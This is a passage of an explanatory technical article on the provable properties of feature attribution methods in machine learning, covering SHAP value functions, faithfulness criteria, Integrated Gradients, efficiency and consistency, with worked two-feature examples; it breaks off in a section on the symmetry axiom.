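# Provable properties of feature attributions when a model's internals are known

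## Feature attributions and what access to a model's internals adds

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much that input contributed to one output. A lender might use one to tell an applicant which entries in a loan application counted against them. Dozens of methods produce attributions, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two attributions for the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is error, but much of it arises because the methods compute different quantities. Mathematical proofs can establish which properties each quantity has.

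What an analyst can prove about an attribution also depends on how much of the model they can see. Black-box access only lets them feed the model inputs and observe its outputs, while white-box access also lets them read its weights, structure and intermediate computations.

### Coalitions and the Shapley value

A model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns one number. For a classifier, that number is usually the score of a single class. An attribution for the input $x$ is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$, with one number per feature. Any such vector fits this definition, even all zeros, so an attribution method must specify how to choose useful numbers.

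The most studied choice comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in the early 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members and the model's output is what they earn. A *coalition* $S$ is a set of features kept at their actual values while the others count as missing. A *value function* $v$ gives, for each coalition, the number that stands for the model's output when only those features are present. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the coalition $S$, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences:

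$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$.

The weight is the probability that, in a random order of the features, the members of $S$ come first and feature $i$ comes next, which happens in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. So if the features are added one at a time, $\phi_i$ is what feature $i$ adds on average over all orders. Methods that compute or estimate this quantity for a model's output are called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

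Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total. But the theorem assumes that $v$ is given, and a model doesn't come with one. A function of two numbers has no output when one of them is missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means.

### Three meanings of "missing"

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) set out the three usual decisions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ denote the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from a second input $z$.

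$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) \quad \text{for one fixed } z$$

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S; z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Baseline SHAP replaces each missing feature with its value in a single reference input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using this method to explain credit denials. The reference is the profile of an approved applicant, and the reasons for denial are the groups of features with the largest Shapley values.

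Interventional SHAP draws the missing features from a distribution $D$, in practice a sample of background data, regardless of the kept features' values, and averages the model's outputs. Conditional SHAP averages only over inputs that match $x$ on the kept features, so the missing features take values that occur alongside the kept ones. The two coincide when the features are statistically independent under $D$, but they differ in most real data. The popular algorithms KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute the interventional version.

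*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) points out that fixed values and independent draws can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. Conditional SHAP avoids these, but it takes more computation and, when features are correlated, can give a non-zero attribution to a feature that has no influence on the output.

A model with two features is small enough to work through in full. Take

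$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$$

at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 3, with the baseline $(0,0)$. The four coalition values are $v(\varnothing) = f(0,0) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 3$. There are two orders of arrival. If feature 1 comes first, it lifts the value from 0 to 1, and feature 2 then lifts it from 1 to 3, so the contributions are 1 and 2. If feature 2 comes first, it adds nothing, and feature 1 then adds 3. Averaging gives

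$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 3) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 0) = 1.$$

Feature 1 keeps the whole of its own term, and the two features split the interaction term evenly.

Now suppose the background data hold two equally common records, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so that the features always match. The model and the input stay the same:

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
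|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseline $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Interventional | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All four rows are correct. With the baseline $(1,0)$, feature 1 already has its actual value, so it gets no credit. The interventional row also uses $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$, although neither input occurs in the data. In the conditional row, knowing either feature reveals the other, so either one alone brings the expected output to 3. They therefore share the credit equally, even though the formula for $f$ treats them differently. This example supports Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that a researcher who reports a feature's Shapley value without naming the value function has reported "an underdetermined quantity".

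### What "faithful" can mean

People who use attributions usually want them to be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a recidivism prediction. The distinction is sound, but "true reasoning process" is harder to define, and Sarpong and Commey note that the tests researchers have built from it are not equivalent. The tests differ in what the attribution scores have to agree with.

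**Agreement with the function.** The weakest test requires only that the attributions sum to the change in output. The pair $(2,1)$ passes, since $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 3$, but so does $(100,-97)$. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) propose a stricter test, in which the sign of a score should match the direction in which the feature moves the output, and its size should match the size of the effect. For smooth models, they define the effect using small changes to the input, which leads them to the gradient. At $(1,1)$ the gradient of the example is $(3,2)$. By this standard, the Shapley values $(2,1)$ have the right signs but the wrong proportions, because they measure the effect of moving from the baseline to $(1,1)$ rather than the effect of a small change at $(1,1)$.

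Potyka and colleagues also describe how an approximation can match a model's outputs and still give a misleading attribution. Suppose a credit model has learned to give low scores to an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A simple approximation that uses only income may reproduce the model's scores well, and an attribution based on it would show no ethnic bias. Changing an applicant's ethnicity while holding income fixed would reveal the mistake.

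**Agreement with interventions.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to define when an attribution is faithful. An attribution is faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the change in output implied by the scores is within $\xi$ of the change observed under the intervention. *Validity* means that the model's training covered the altered states, so its response isn't extrapolation.

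The two-feature example shows how much faithfulness depends on the family of interventions. Resetting feature 1 to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, a drop of 3, but its Shapley value is 2. Resetting feature 2 lowers the output from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, but its Shapley value is 1. Resetting both gives a drop of 3, which equals the sum of the Shapley values. So $(2,1)$ is faithful with tolerance 0 if the only intervention is to remove both features, but needs tolerance 1 if single removals count. No other pair fits all three removals either, because it would need $\phi_1 = 3$, $\phi_2 = 2$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 3$. When features interact, one number per feature cannot match the effect of every removal.

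Madsen and colleagues criticize the validity of perturbation methods, including SHAP, because the usual replacement values create kinds of input the model wasn't trained on. This criticism applies more to baseline and interventional SHAP than to conditional SHAP, which evaluates the model only on inputs that occur together. Validity also depends on how the model was trained, and reading its weights won't necessarily show what data was used.

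Tests that all work by intervention can still rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an example in which a model with four features gives a score of 20, and removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions on three tests: the mean squared error in predicting those four drops, the drop when only the two top-ranked features are kept, and the drop when those two are removed.

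| Attribution | Squared error (lower is better) | Drop, top two kept (lower is better) | Drop, top two removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test has a different winner, and the score in the example never falls when a feature is added, so the disagreement doesn't depend on an unusual model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the tests is a noisy measurement of a single underlying faithfulness. The term "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an attribution should show, so evaluators have to decide that from the intended use before anyone can measure how well the attribution shows it.

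With white-box access, an analyst can alter a model's internal variables as well as its inputs. Passing an input-output test does not guarantee that an attribution method will predict the effects of these internal changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features of a model and compared the scores with the effects of steering, which means pushing those features up or down. In the linear arm of the experiment, SHAP scores correlated only modestly with the size of the effects (0.256) and not detectably with their direction (−0.054).

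**Agreement with the mechanism.** A network could compute the example by adding the two terms $x_1$ and $2x_1x_2$, or by scaling $x_1$ by the factor $1 + 2x_2$. Both computations give the same output for every input, so the coalition values are also the same, and the Shapley values are 2 and 1 in both cases. An attribution built only from coalition values therefore can't be used to determine which computation the network performed. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues add a condition for models that are interpretable by design, which they call nativeness. It requires the variables that receive credit to be part of the computation that produces the output.

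Access to a model's internals doesn't by itself guarantee a correct account of how the model computes its output. Researchers often study a network through transcoders, substitute components trained to reproduce what its layers do in a more readable form. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small Boolean model whose true workings were known, that these substitutes could match the model's behavior while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

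### The definition and the computed number

Whether a method has a property can be a question about its definition or about the number a program computed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same distinction across 24 algorithms, separating how each one removes features from how it makes the calculation tractable. The way features are removed determines the quantity to be calculated, and the calculation may or may not produce that quantity.

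A theorem about Shapley values may not apply to estimates of them. Suppose the program in the example samples a single order of arrival instead of averaging over both. It will print $(1,2)$ or $(3,0)$, never the exact values $(2,1)$. Both results still sum to 3, but $(1,2)$ ranks the features in the wrong order. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, has a milder form of the same weakness. It returns the exact values, with all their properties, if it includes every coalition, but Sarpong and Commey note that random variation in a finite sample can break some of those properties.

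Knowing a model's internals changes little about how Shapley values are defined. Calculating the values 2 and 1 took only four queries to $f$, and any theorem about Shapley values holds whether or not the internals are known. The weights also don't determine what "missing" should mean. White-box access does make other definitions of attribution available, such as rules that pass credit backward through a network layer by layer, but these can depend on the network's implementation, which Shapley values do not. Access also lets an analyst check a theorem's premises. If every weight leading out of a feature is zero, the feature cannot affect the output, whereas failing to find an effect with black-box queries doesn't prove there is none.

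Access to a model's internals can make exact SHAP values much easier to compute. Without a shortcut, an algorithm must evaluate all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. That is over a billion for 30 features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact evaluation at about 20. In a linear model, however, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition under baseline or interventional SHAP, so one multiplication replaces the whole sum. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the kind of model. Marzouk and colleagues prove that for several types of neural network, even baseline SHAP, the simplest version, is intractable in the worst case.

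Where no shortcut to the exact value exists, a verifier may still be able to prove lower and upper bounds on it. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the output, and either proves the claim for every input in the region or finds a counterexample. Leading verifiers do this largely by using the weights to propagate lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer.

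Queries alone cannot replace such a proof over a continuous region, because without some assumption about $f$, the model could behave differently between the points tested. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) apply the same bounding technique to marginal contributions, many coalitions at a time, and obtain lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain the exact Shapley value. These bounds apply to the interventional value function they chose, and the proof does not show whether that choice was right.

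## Efficiency, or attributions that add up to the output

An attribution is *efficient* if its numbers add up to the model's output minus a reference output. In terms of a value function,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

The first term on the right is the value with every feature present, which is the output $f(x)$. The second is the value with every feature missing, which serves as the reference. For baseline SHAP the reference is the output for the baseline input, and for interventional and conditional SHAP it is the average output over the background data. So an efficient attribution doesn't always add up to the output. In the example $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, where the output is 3, the interventional values 1 and 0.5 add up to only 1.5, because the average output over the two background records is 1.5.

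The term *efficiency* comes from game theory, where an efficient division distributes all the earnings. Sarpong and Commey list its other names: *completeness* in work on gradient methods, *local accuracy* in work on SHAP, and *summation-to-delta* in work on DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backward through a network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another backward method, imposes the stricter condition that total credit stay the same at every layer, which implies efficiency with a reference of zero.

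### Why Shapley values are efficient

Take three features that arrive in the order 2, 3, 1. Their marginal contributions add up to

$$[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{2,3\}) - v(\{2\})] + [v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{2,3\})].$$

When features are added one at a time, the sum of their contributions includes each intermediate value once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it equals $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. This holds for every order, so Shapley values, which average each feature's contributions over all orders, also sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

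This proof doesn't require the orders to have equal weight. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) points out that any probability distribution over orders gives an efficient attribution, and describes one proposal that picks the distribution to reflect a known causal structure among the features. Even a single order gives an efficient attribution, which is why the one-order estimates $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$ both had the right total.

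### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for differentiable models that reaches the same total by another route. With a baseline $z$, Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the number

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z + \alpha(x - z)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $z + \alpha(x - z)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, changing all the features together. The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$ at that point. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change. Software normally computes the gradients by working backward through the network's layers, so this counts as a white-box method.

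The averaging matters because a model can be flat at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant, so the gradient at the input $x = 2$ is zero. The average gradient between the baseline and the input is $\tfrac12$, and multiplying it by the distance 2 gives the correct change of 1.

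To prove efficiency for any number of features, let $g(\alpha) = f(z + \alpha(x - z))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - z_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(z).$$

This is the fundamental theorem of line integrals, applied to a straight line. It needs the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. ReLU networks have creases where the slope jumps, but a line that crosses a crease meets it at one point, which doesn't affect the integral. The requirement can fail when the line runs along a crease. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The two features are equal all along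 the line, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it and Integrated Gradients is undefined. Baseline SHAP still gives each feature $\tfrac12$.

The two proofs are closely related because each order of arrival traces a path from the baseline to the input, moving one feature at a time. The path affects each feature's share of the change in output but not the total, which depends only on the endpoints.

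### One total, several divisions

Both methods give $(2,1)$ for $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, so a different function is needed to separate them. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$$

at the input $(1,1)$, again with the baseline $(0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1.

For baseline SHAP, $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ are both 0, so whichever feature is added second contributes the whole 1, and each feature averages $\tfrac12$. For Integrated Gradients, the partial derivatives at each point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ on the line are $x_2^2 = \alpha^2$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which integrate to $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. *Gradient times input* needs less computation because it uses the partial derivatives only at the input, multiplying each by its feature's value. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(1,2)$, so the attributions are 1 and 2.

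| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Gradient times input overshoots because the output along the line is $\alpha^3$, which is three times as steep at the end as on average. The method would be efficient if the output rose from zero at a constant rate. Sarpong and Commey say this requires a linear model, which is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network with no added constants (biases), doubling the input doubles the output, so the output rises steadily from the zero baseline even though the network isn't linear. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hesse and colleagues that a single gradient is enough for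 such networks.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that Integrated Gradients generally loses efficiency when some parts of the line are weighted more heavily than others. With the weight $2\alpha$, which favors points near the input, the attributions in the example are $\tfrac12$ and 1, which add up to $\tfrac32$.

The methods in the first two rows of the table are both efficient, but they differ on whether feature 2 matters more than feature 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the general rule behind them. Shapley values divide a term equally among its features if it vanishes when any of them is absent, while Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. They find the equal division unsophisticated for a term like $x_1^{100}x_2$, where Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101. For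 $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to feature 1, which is smaller all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

The choice should depend partly on what the features are. Baseline SHAP uses only the values of $f$ at the four corners of the square, where $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are identical. If a feature can only be present or absent, such as whether an applicant has a guarantor, the model's behavior between the corners is irrelevant, and an exponent is no reason to give a feature more credit. For a continuous feature such as income, the intermediate values are possible inputs, so the case for counting them is stronger.

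### How little efficiency rules out

Efficiency is a single equation in $n$ unknowns, so it leaves $n - 1$ of the attributions free. This is why a pair like $(100,-97)$ can satisfy it for $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. A method that always gives the whole difference to the first feature is efficient for every model and every input.

Nearly any other method can be made efficient by rescaling. If the numbers have a non-zero sum, multiplying each of them by

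$$\frac{f(x) - f(z)}{\sum_j \phi_j}$$

produces the right total. Applied to gradient times input for $x_1x_2^2$, this happens to give the Integrated Gradients answer, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. For $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ it turns $(3,2)$ into $(1.8, 1.2)$, which matches neither Integrated Gradients nor baseline SHAP. Random numbers can be rescaled in the same way.

Efficiency doesn't guarantee credit for the only feature that changed. Suppose the baseline for $x_1x_2^2$ is $(0,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$. Only feature 1 differs from the input $(1,1)$, and the output still rises from 0 to 1, but an attribution that gives 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2 is efficient. Sundararajan and colleagues had written that efficiency prevents this. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, clarify that efficiency prevents it only for methods that also give zero to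 unchanged features, as Integrated Gradients does through the factor $x_i - z_i$. They also show that the original claim of uniqueness for such methods needs a further condition.

### Why a correct sum is weak evidence

Efficiency is a theorem about exact values, so the sum can serve as a test of computed ones. How useful the test is depends on how the program arrives at the sum.

KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the values of the coalitions it samples. Its weighting scheme gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the program treats those two as constraints that the fit must satisfy exactly. Together they give the efficiency equation. For $x_1x_2^2$, suppose the sample contains the coalition $\{1\}$ but not $\{2\}$. The fit then minimizes $(0 - \phi_1)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$ and returns $(0,1)$, with each value off by $\tfrac12$. With both coalitions in the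 sample, the fit minimizes $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$ under the same constraint and returns the exact values, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The sum is 1 in both cases, so checking it cannot detect the sampling error.

Integrated Gradients is different, because nothing forces its computed values to add up. Programs usually replace the integral with an average of the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points, and a gap between the sum and the change in output proves that the numerical integral is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the integral within 5%, and they advise developers to check for a gap and add steps if the two numbers don't roughly match. In the $x_1x_2^2$ example, their formula with one step is gradient times input, which sums to 3. Ten steps give a sum of 1.155, and a hundred give 1.015.

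The absence of a gap proves much less, because the gap is the sum of the errors in the individual attributions and errors of opposite sign cancel. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

at $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$. The exact attributions are 2 and −1. With $m$ steps the formula returns $2 + 1/m$ and $-1 - 1/m$, so a single step gives 3 and −2. The sum is exactly 1 for every $m$, and neither attribution is ever exact.

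Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured how large such errors are in practice in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is linear between its creases, so its gradient is constant on each piece of the line. Their algorithm uses the weights to find where the line crosses a crease, then adds up one gradient per piece, weighted by the piece's length, to get the exact integral. They applied it to three image classifiers, with a black image as the baseline, and compared the results with the usual approximation, using enough steps for the attributions to add up approximately. The approximation's mean relative errors were 25%, 24% and 45%. This shows that the recommended check can pass attributions that are far off. It doesn't show that large errors usually cancel, because a stricter tolerance on the sum might have caught some of this error. Measuring the error required an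 exact answer, which could be computed only because the weights were known.

The exact calculation took between about 2,600 and 14,000 gradients per image on average. Approximations came consistently within 5% of the exact result with far fewer gradients, averaging about 137 to 269 for the standard rule and 92 to 223 for the trapezoidal rule, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore recommend running the exact method on a test set to decide how many steps later approximations should use. Where that isn't feasible, a developer can at least check whether the individual attributions stop changing much as the number of steps grows. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to models of the Earth system, tracks the convergence of the attribution maps and rankings separately from the error in the attributions' sum.

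Some models can be designed so that no such check is needed. Feng and colleagues build a network for graph data entirely from polynomial operations, so the gradient along the line is a polynomial of known maximum degree. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $m$ suitably placed points integrates polynomials of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. Two points are enough for $x_1x_2^2$. A network with $L$ of their polynomial blocks needs $2^{L-1}$ points, and every attribution is then exact up to rounding. The guarantee covers the raw class score but not the probability computed from it, and it isn't available for an ordinary ReLU network.

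### The case for efficiency, and its price

Efficiency is still useful because it puts attributions in the same unit as the model's output. If a model sets an insurance premium in dollars, the attributions are also in dollars, and they sum to the difference between the customer's premium and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use insurance premiums as their example of a case where the score itself matters, not just which label scores highest. A gradient alone is a rate of change, and it makes no sense to add a rate per year of age to a rate per dollar of income.

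Some uses require attributions that add up to the whole change in output. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with bank stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, where an analyst has to explain why this run's forecast differs from the last one. The previous run is a natural baseline, and an unexplained remainder would be a defect in the explanation. The paper also notes that Integrated Gradients fails for some changes, because there is no smooth path between two versions of the code or into a management decision. It recommends treating such changes as all-or-nothing players in a Shapley calculation.

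Il Idrissi and colleagues go further and argue that efficiency is the one classical property that matters for explaining models, because it ties the attribution to the quantity under study. In their view, the other properties mostly govern how to summarize the coalition values, and the choice of summary matters less than the choice of value function. They are right about the value function. But the first-feature-takes-all rule also satisfies efficiency, and it is useless. Efficiency can only give the attributions a unit, so some other rule has to make them informative.

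Attributions that add up to the output have to divide interactions by convention. In $x_1x_2^2$, neither feature produces anything without the other, and the function doesn't determine how much of the joint result belongs to each. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the problem with *Harsanyi dividends*, which measure what each coalition adds beyond the coalitions inside it. For $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ with the zero baseline, feature 1 has a dividend of 1, feature 2 has none, and the pair has 2. Shapley values split the pair's dividend equally, giving $(2,1)$. Assigning it all to feature 1 gives $(3,0)$, and assigning it all to feature 2 gives $(1,2)$. These attributions and all those in between satisfy efficiency.

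One way to avoid splitting the joint effect is to report the dividends themselves. They still add up to the total, but there can be one for every non-empty coalition, which is usually far too many to read. Another is to give up efficiency and report how much the output drops when each feature is removed on its own. For $x_1x_2^2$ that gives 1 and 1, because removing either feature brings the output down to 0. These numbers add up to twice the total change in output, but each is the correct effect of removing that feature, which $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13$ are not.

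## Consistency, and zero credit for unused features

Efficiency fixes the total of an attribution for one model. Consistency limits how a feature's score may change from one model to another. Suppose a developer changes a model so that feature $i$ adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before. An attribution method is *consistent* if the feature's score never falls after such a change. If $v$ and $v'$ are the value functions of the old and new models for the same input, then

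$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}$$

must imply $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$. Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave this definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP.

Shapley values are consistent because each is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions, with positive weights that are the same for every model. If none of those contributions falls when the model changes, the average can't fall either.

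### The fever-and-cough trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show what can happen without consistency. They compare two decision trees that score a patient's risk of a disease from two symptoms. Model A outputs 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B does the same but adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average outputs are 20 and 25. The symptoms are also independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree. For a patient with both symptoms, the coalition values are:

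| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{\text{fever}\})$ | $v(\{\text{cough}\})$ | $v(\{\text{fever, cough}\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 25 | 45 | 50 | 90 |

In model A, cough adds 20 on its own and 40 after fever. In model B, it adds 25 and 45, so its SHAP credit rises from 30 to 35. Fever adds 20 on its own and 40 after cough in both models, so its credit stays at 30.

The Saabas method, an older technique for trees, follows the patient's path from the root to a leaf. At each split, it credits the change in average output to the feature tested there. Model A tests fever first, which moves the average from 20 to 40, and the cough test then moves it to 80. Model B tests cough first, which moves the average from 25 to 50, and the fever test then moves it to 90.

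| Model | Cough, SHAP | Fever, SHAP | Cough, Saabas | Fever, Saabas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 25 | 40 |

Both methods are efficient, with credits totaling 60 for the first model and 65 for the second. But the Saabas credit for cough falls from 40 to 25 when the model relies more on cough, and the credit for fever doubles although fever's marginal contributions haven't changed.

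Two common measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset have the same defect. *Gain* is the total reduction in error from a feature's splits. Using mean squared error, cough's gain falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B. The number of splits on cough falls from 2 to 1, because each tree tests one symptom at the top and the other in both branches below. Lundberg and colleagues note that many feature-selection methods rely on gain.

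They also asked 34 people to divide model A's 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms, and an equal split was the most common answer. This shows that people find the SHAP values for model A plausible. It isn't evidence about consistency, because nobody had to compare two models.

### Two uniqueness theorems

Shapley's theorem concerns rules that assign an attribution to every value function on a set of features. In the form that *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives, exactly one rule meets these four conditions:

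- *Efficiency*: the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- *Symmetry*: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither feature, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- *Null feature*: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- *Linearity*: the attribution for $av + bw$ is $a$ times the attribution for $v$ plus $b$ times the attribution for $w$.

The proof uses the Harsanyi dividends from the previous section. Apart from a constant, any value function is a sum of simple functions, one for each coalition. Each simple function equals its coalition's dividend when all the members are present and zero otherwise. Features outside the coalition are null in that function and get zero, while its members are interchangeable and get equal shares. By linearity, a feature's total attribution is the sum of its shares. For $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ with the zero baseline,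 the result is $(2,1)$.

Linearity is convenient for this proof, but it's less obviously a requirement of fairness than the other conditions. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a 1982 working paper that led to a 1985 journal article, Young replaced linearity and the null-feature condition with strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee later called consistency. He proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule.

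The same example shows how the proof works. If a feature has the same marginal contributions under two value functions, consistency applies in both directions, so the feature must get the same credit under both. Feature 2 contributes 0 on its own and 2 after feature 1, as it does in the simpler model $2x_1x_2$. In that model the features are interchangeable and share a total of 2, so each gets 1. Feature 2 must then get 1 in the original model, and efficiency leaves 2 for feature 1. Young extends this argument by induction to any number of features. He also derives the null-feature property instead of assuming it. When $v$ is zero everywhere, symmetry and efficiency give every feature zero. A null feature in any other model has the same marginal contributions as it has under this $v$, so it also gets zero.

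Integrated Gradients is not consistent in this sense. With the zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ have the same coalition values, so a consistent method must give feature 1 the same credit in both. Integrated Gradients gives it $\tfrac12$ in the first and $\tfrac13$ in the second. Whether this counts against the method depends on whether the model's behavior between the baseline and the input should matter. A version of consistency that compares partial derivatives instead of coalition values would allow the difference.

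Both theorems place conditions on a rule for many value functions, but a person explaining one prediction has only one, $v$. Neyman (1989) shows in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that, to determine the Shapley value of $v$, it's enough to impose Shapley's conditions only on the value functions built by adding and subtracting the *subgames* of $v$, in which only some of the features can contribute.

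### Why symmetry is necessary

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that efficiency, consistency and a condition called missingness are not enough to single out Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee had written that they are, and that symmetry is redundant when the theorem is applied to models. The counterexample adds the features in one fixed order for every model and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output. This method is efficient, and it is consistent because each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions.

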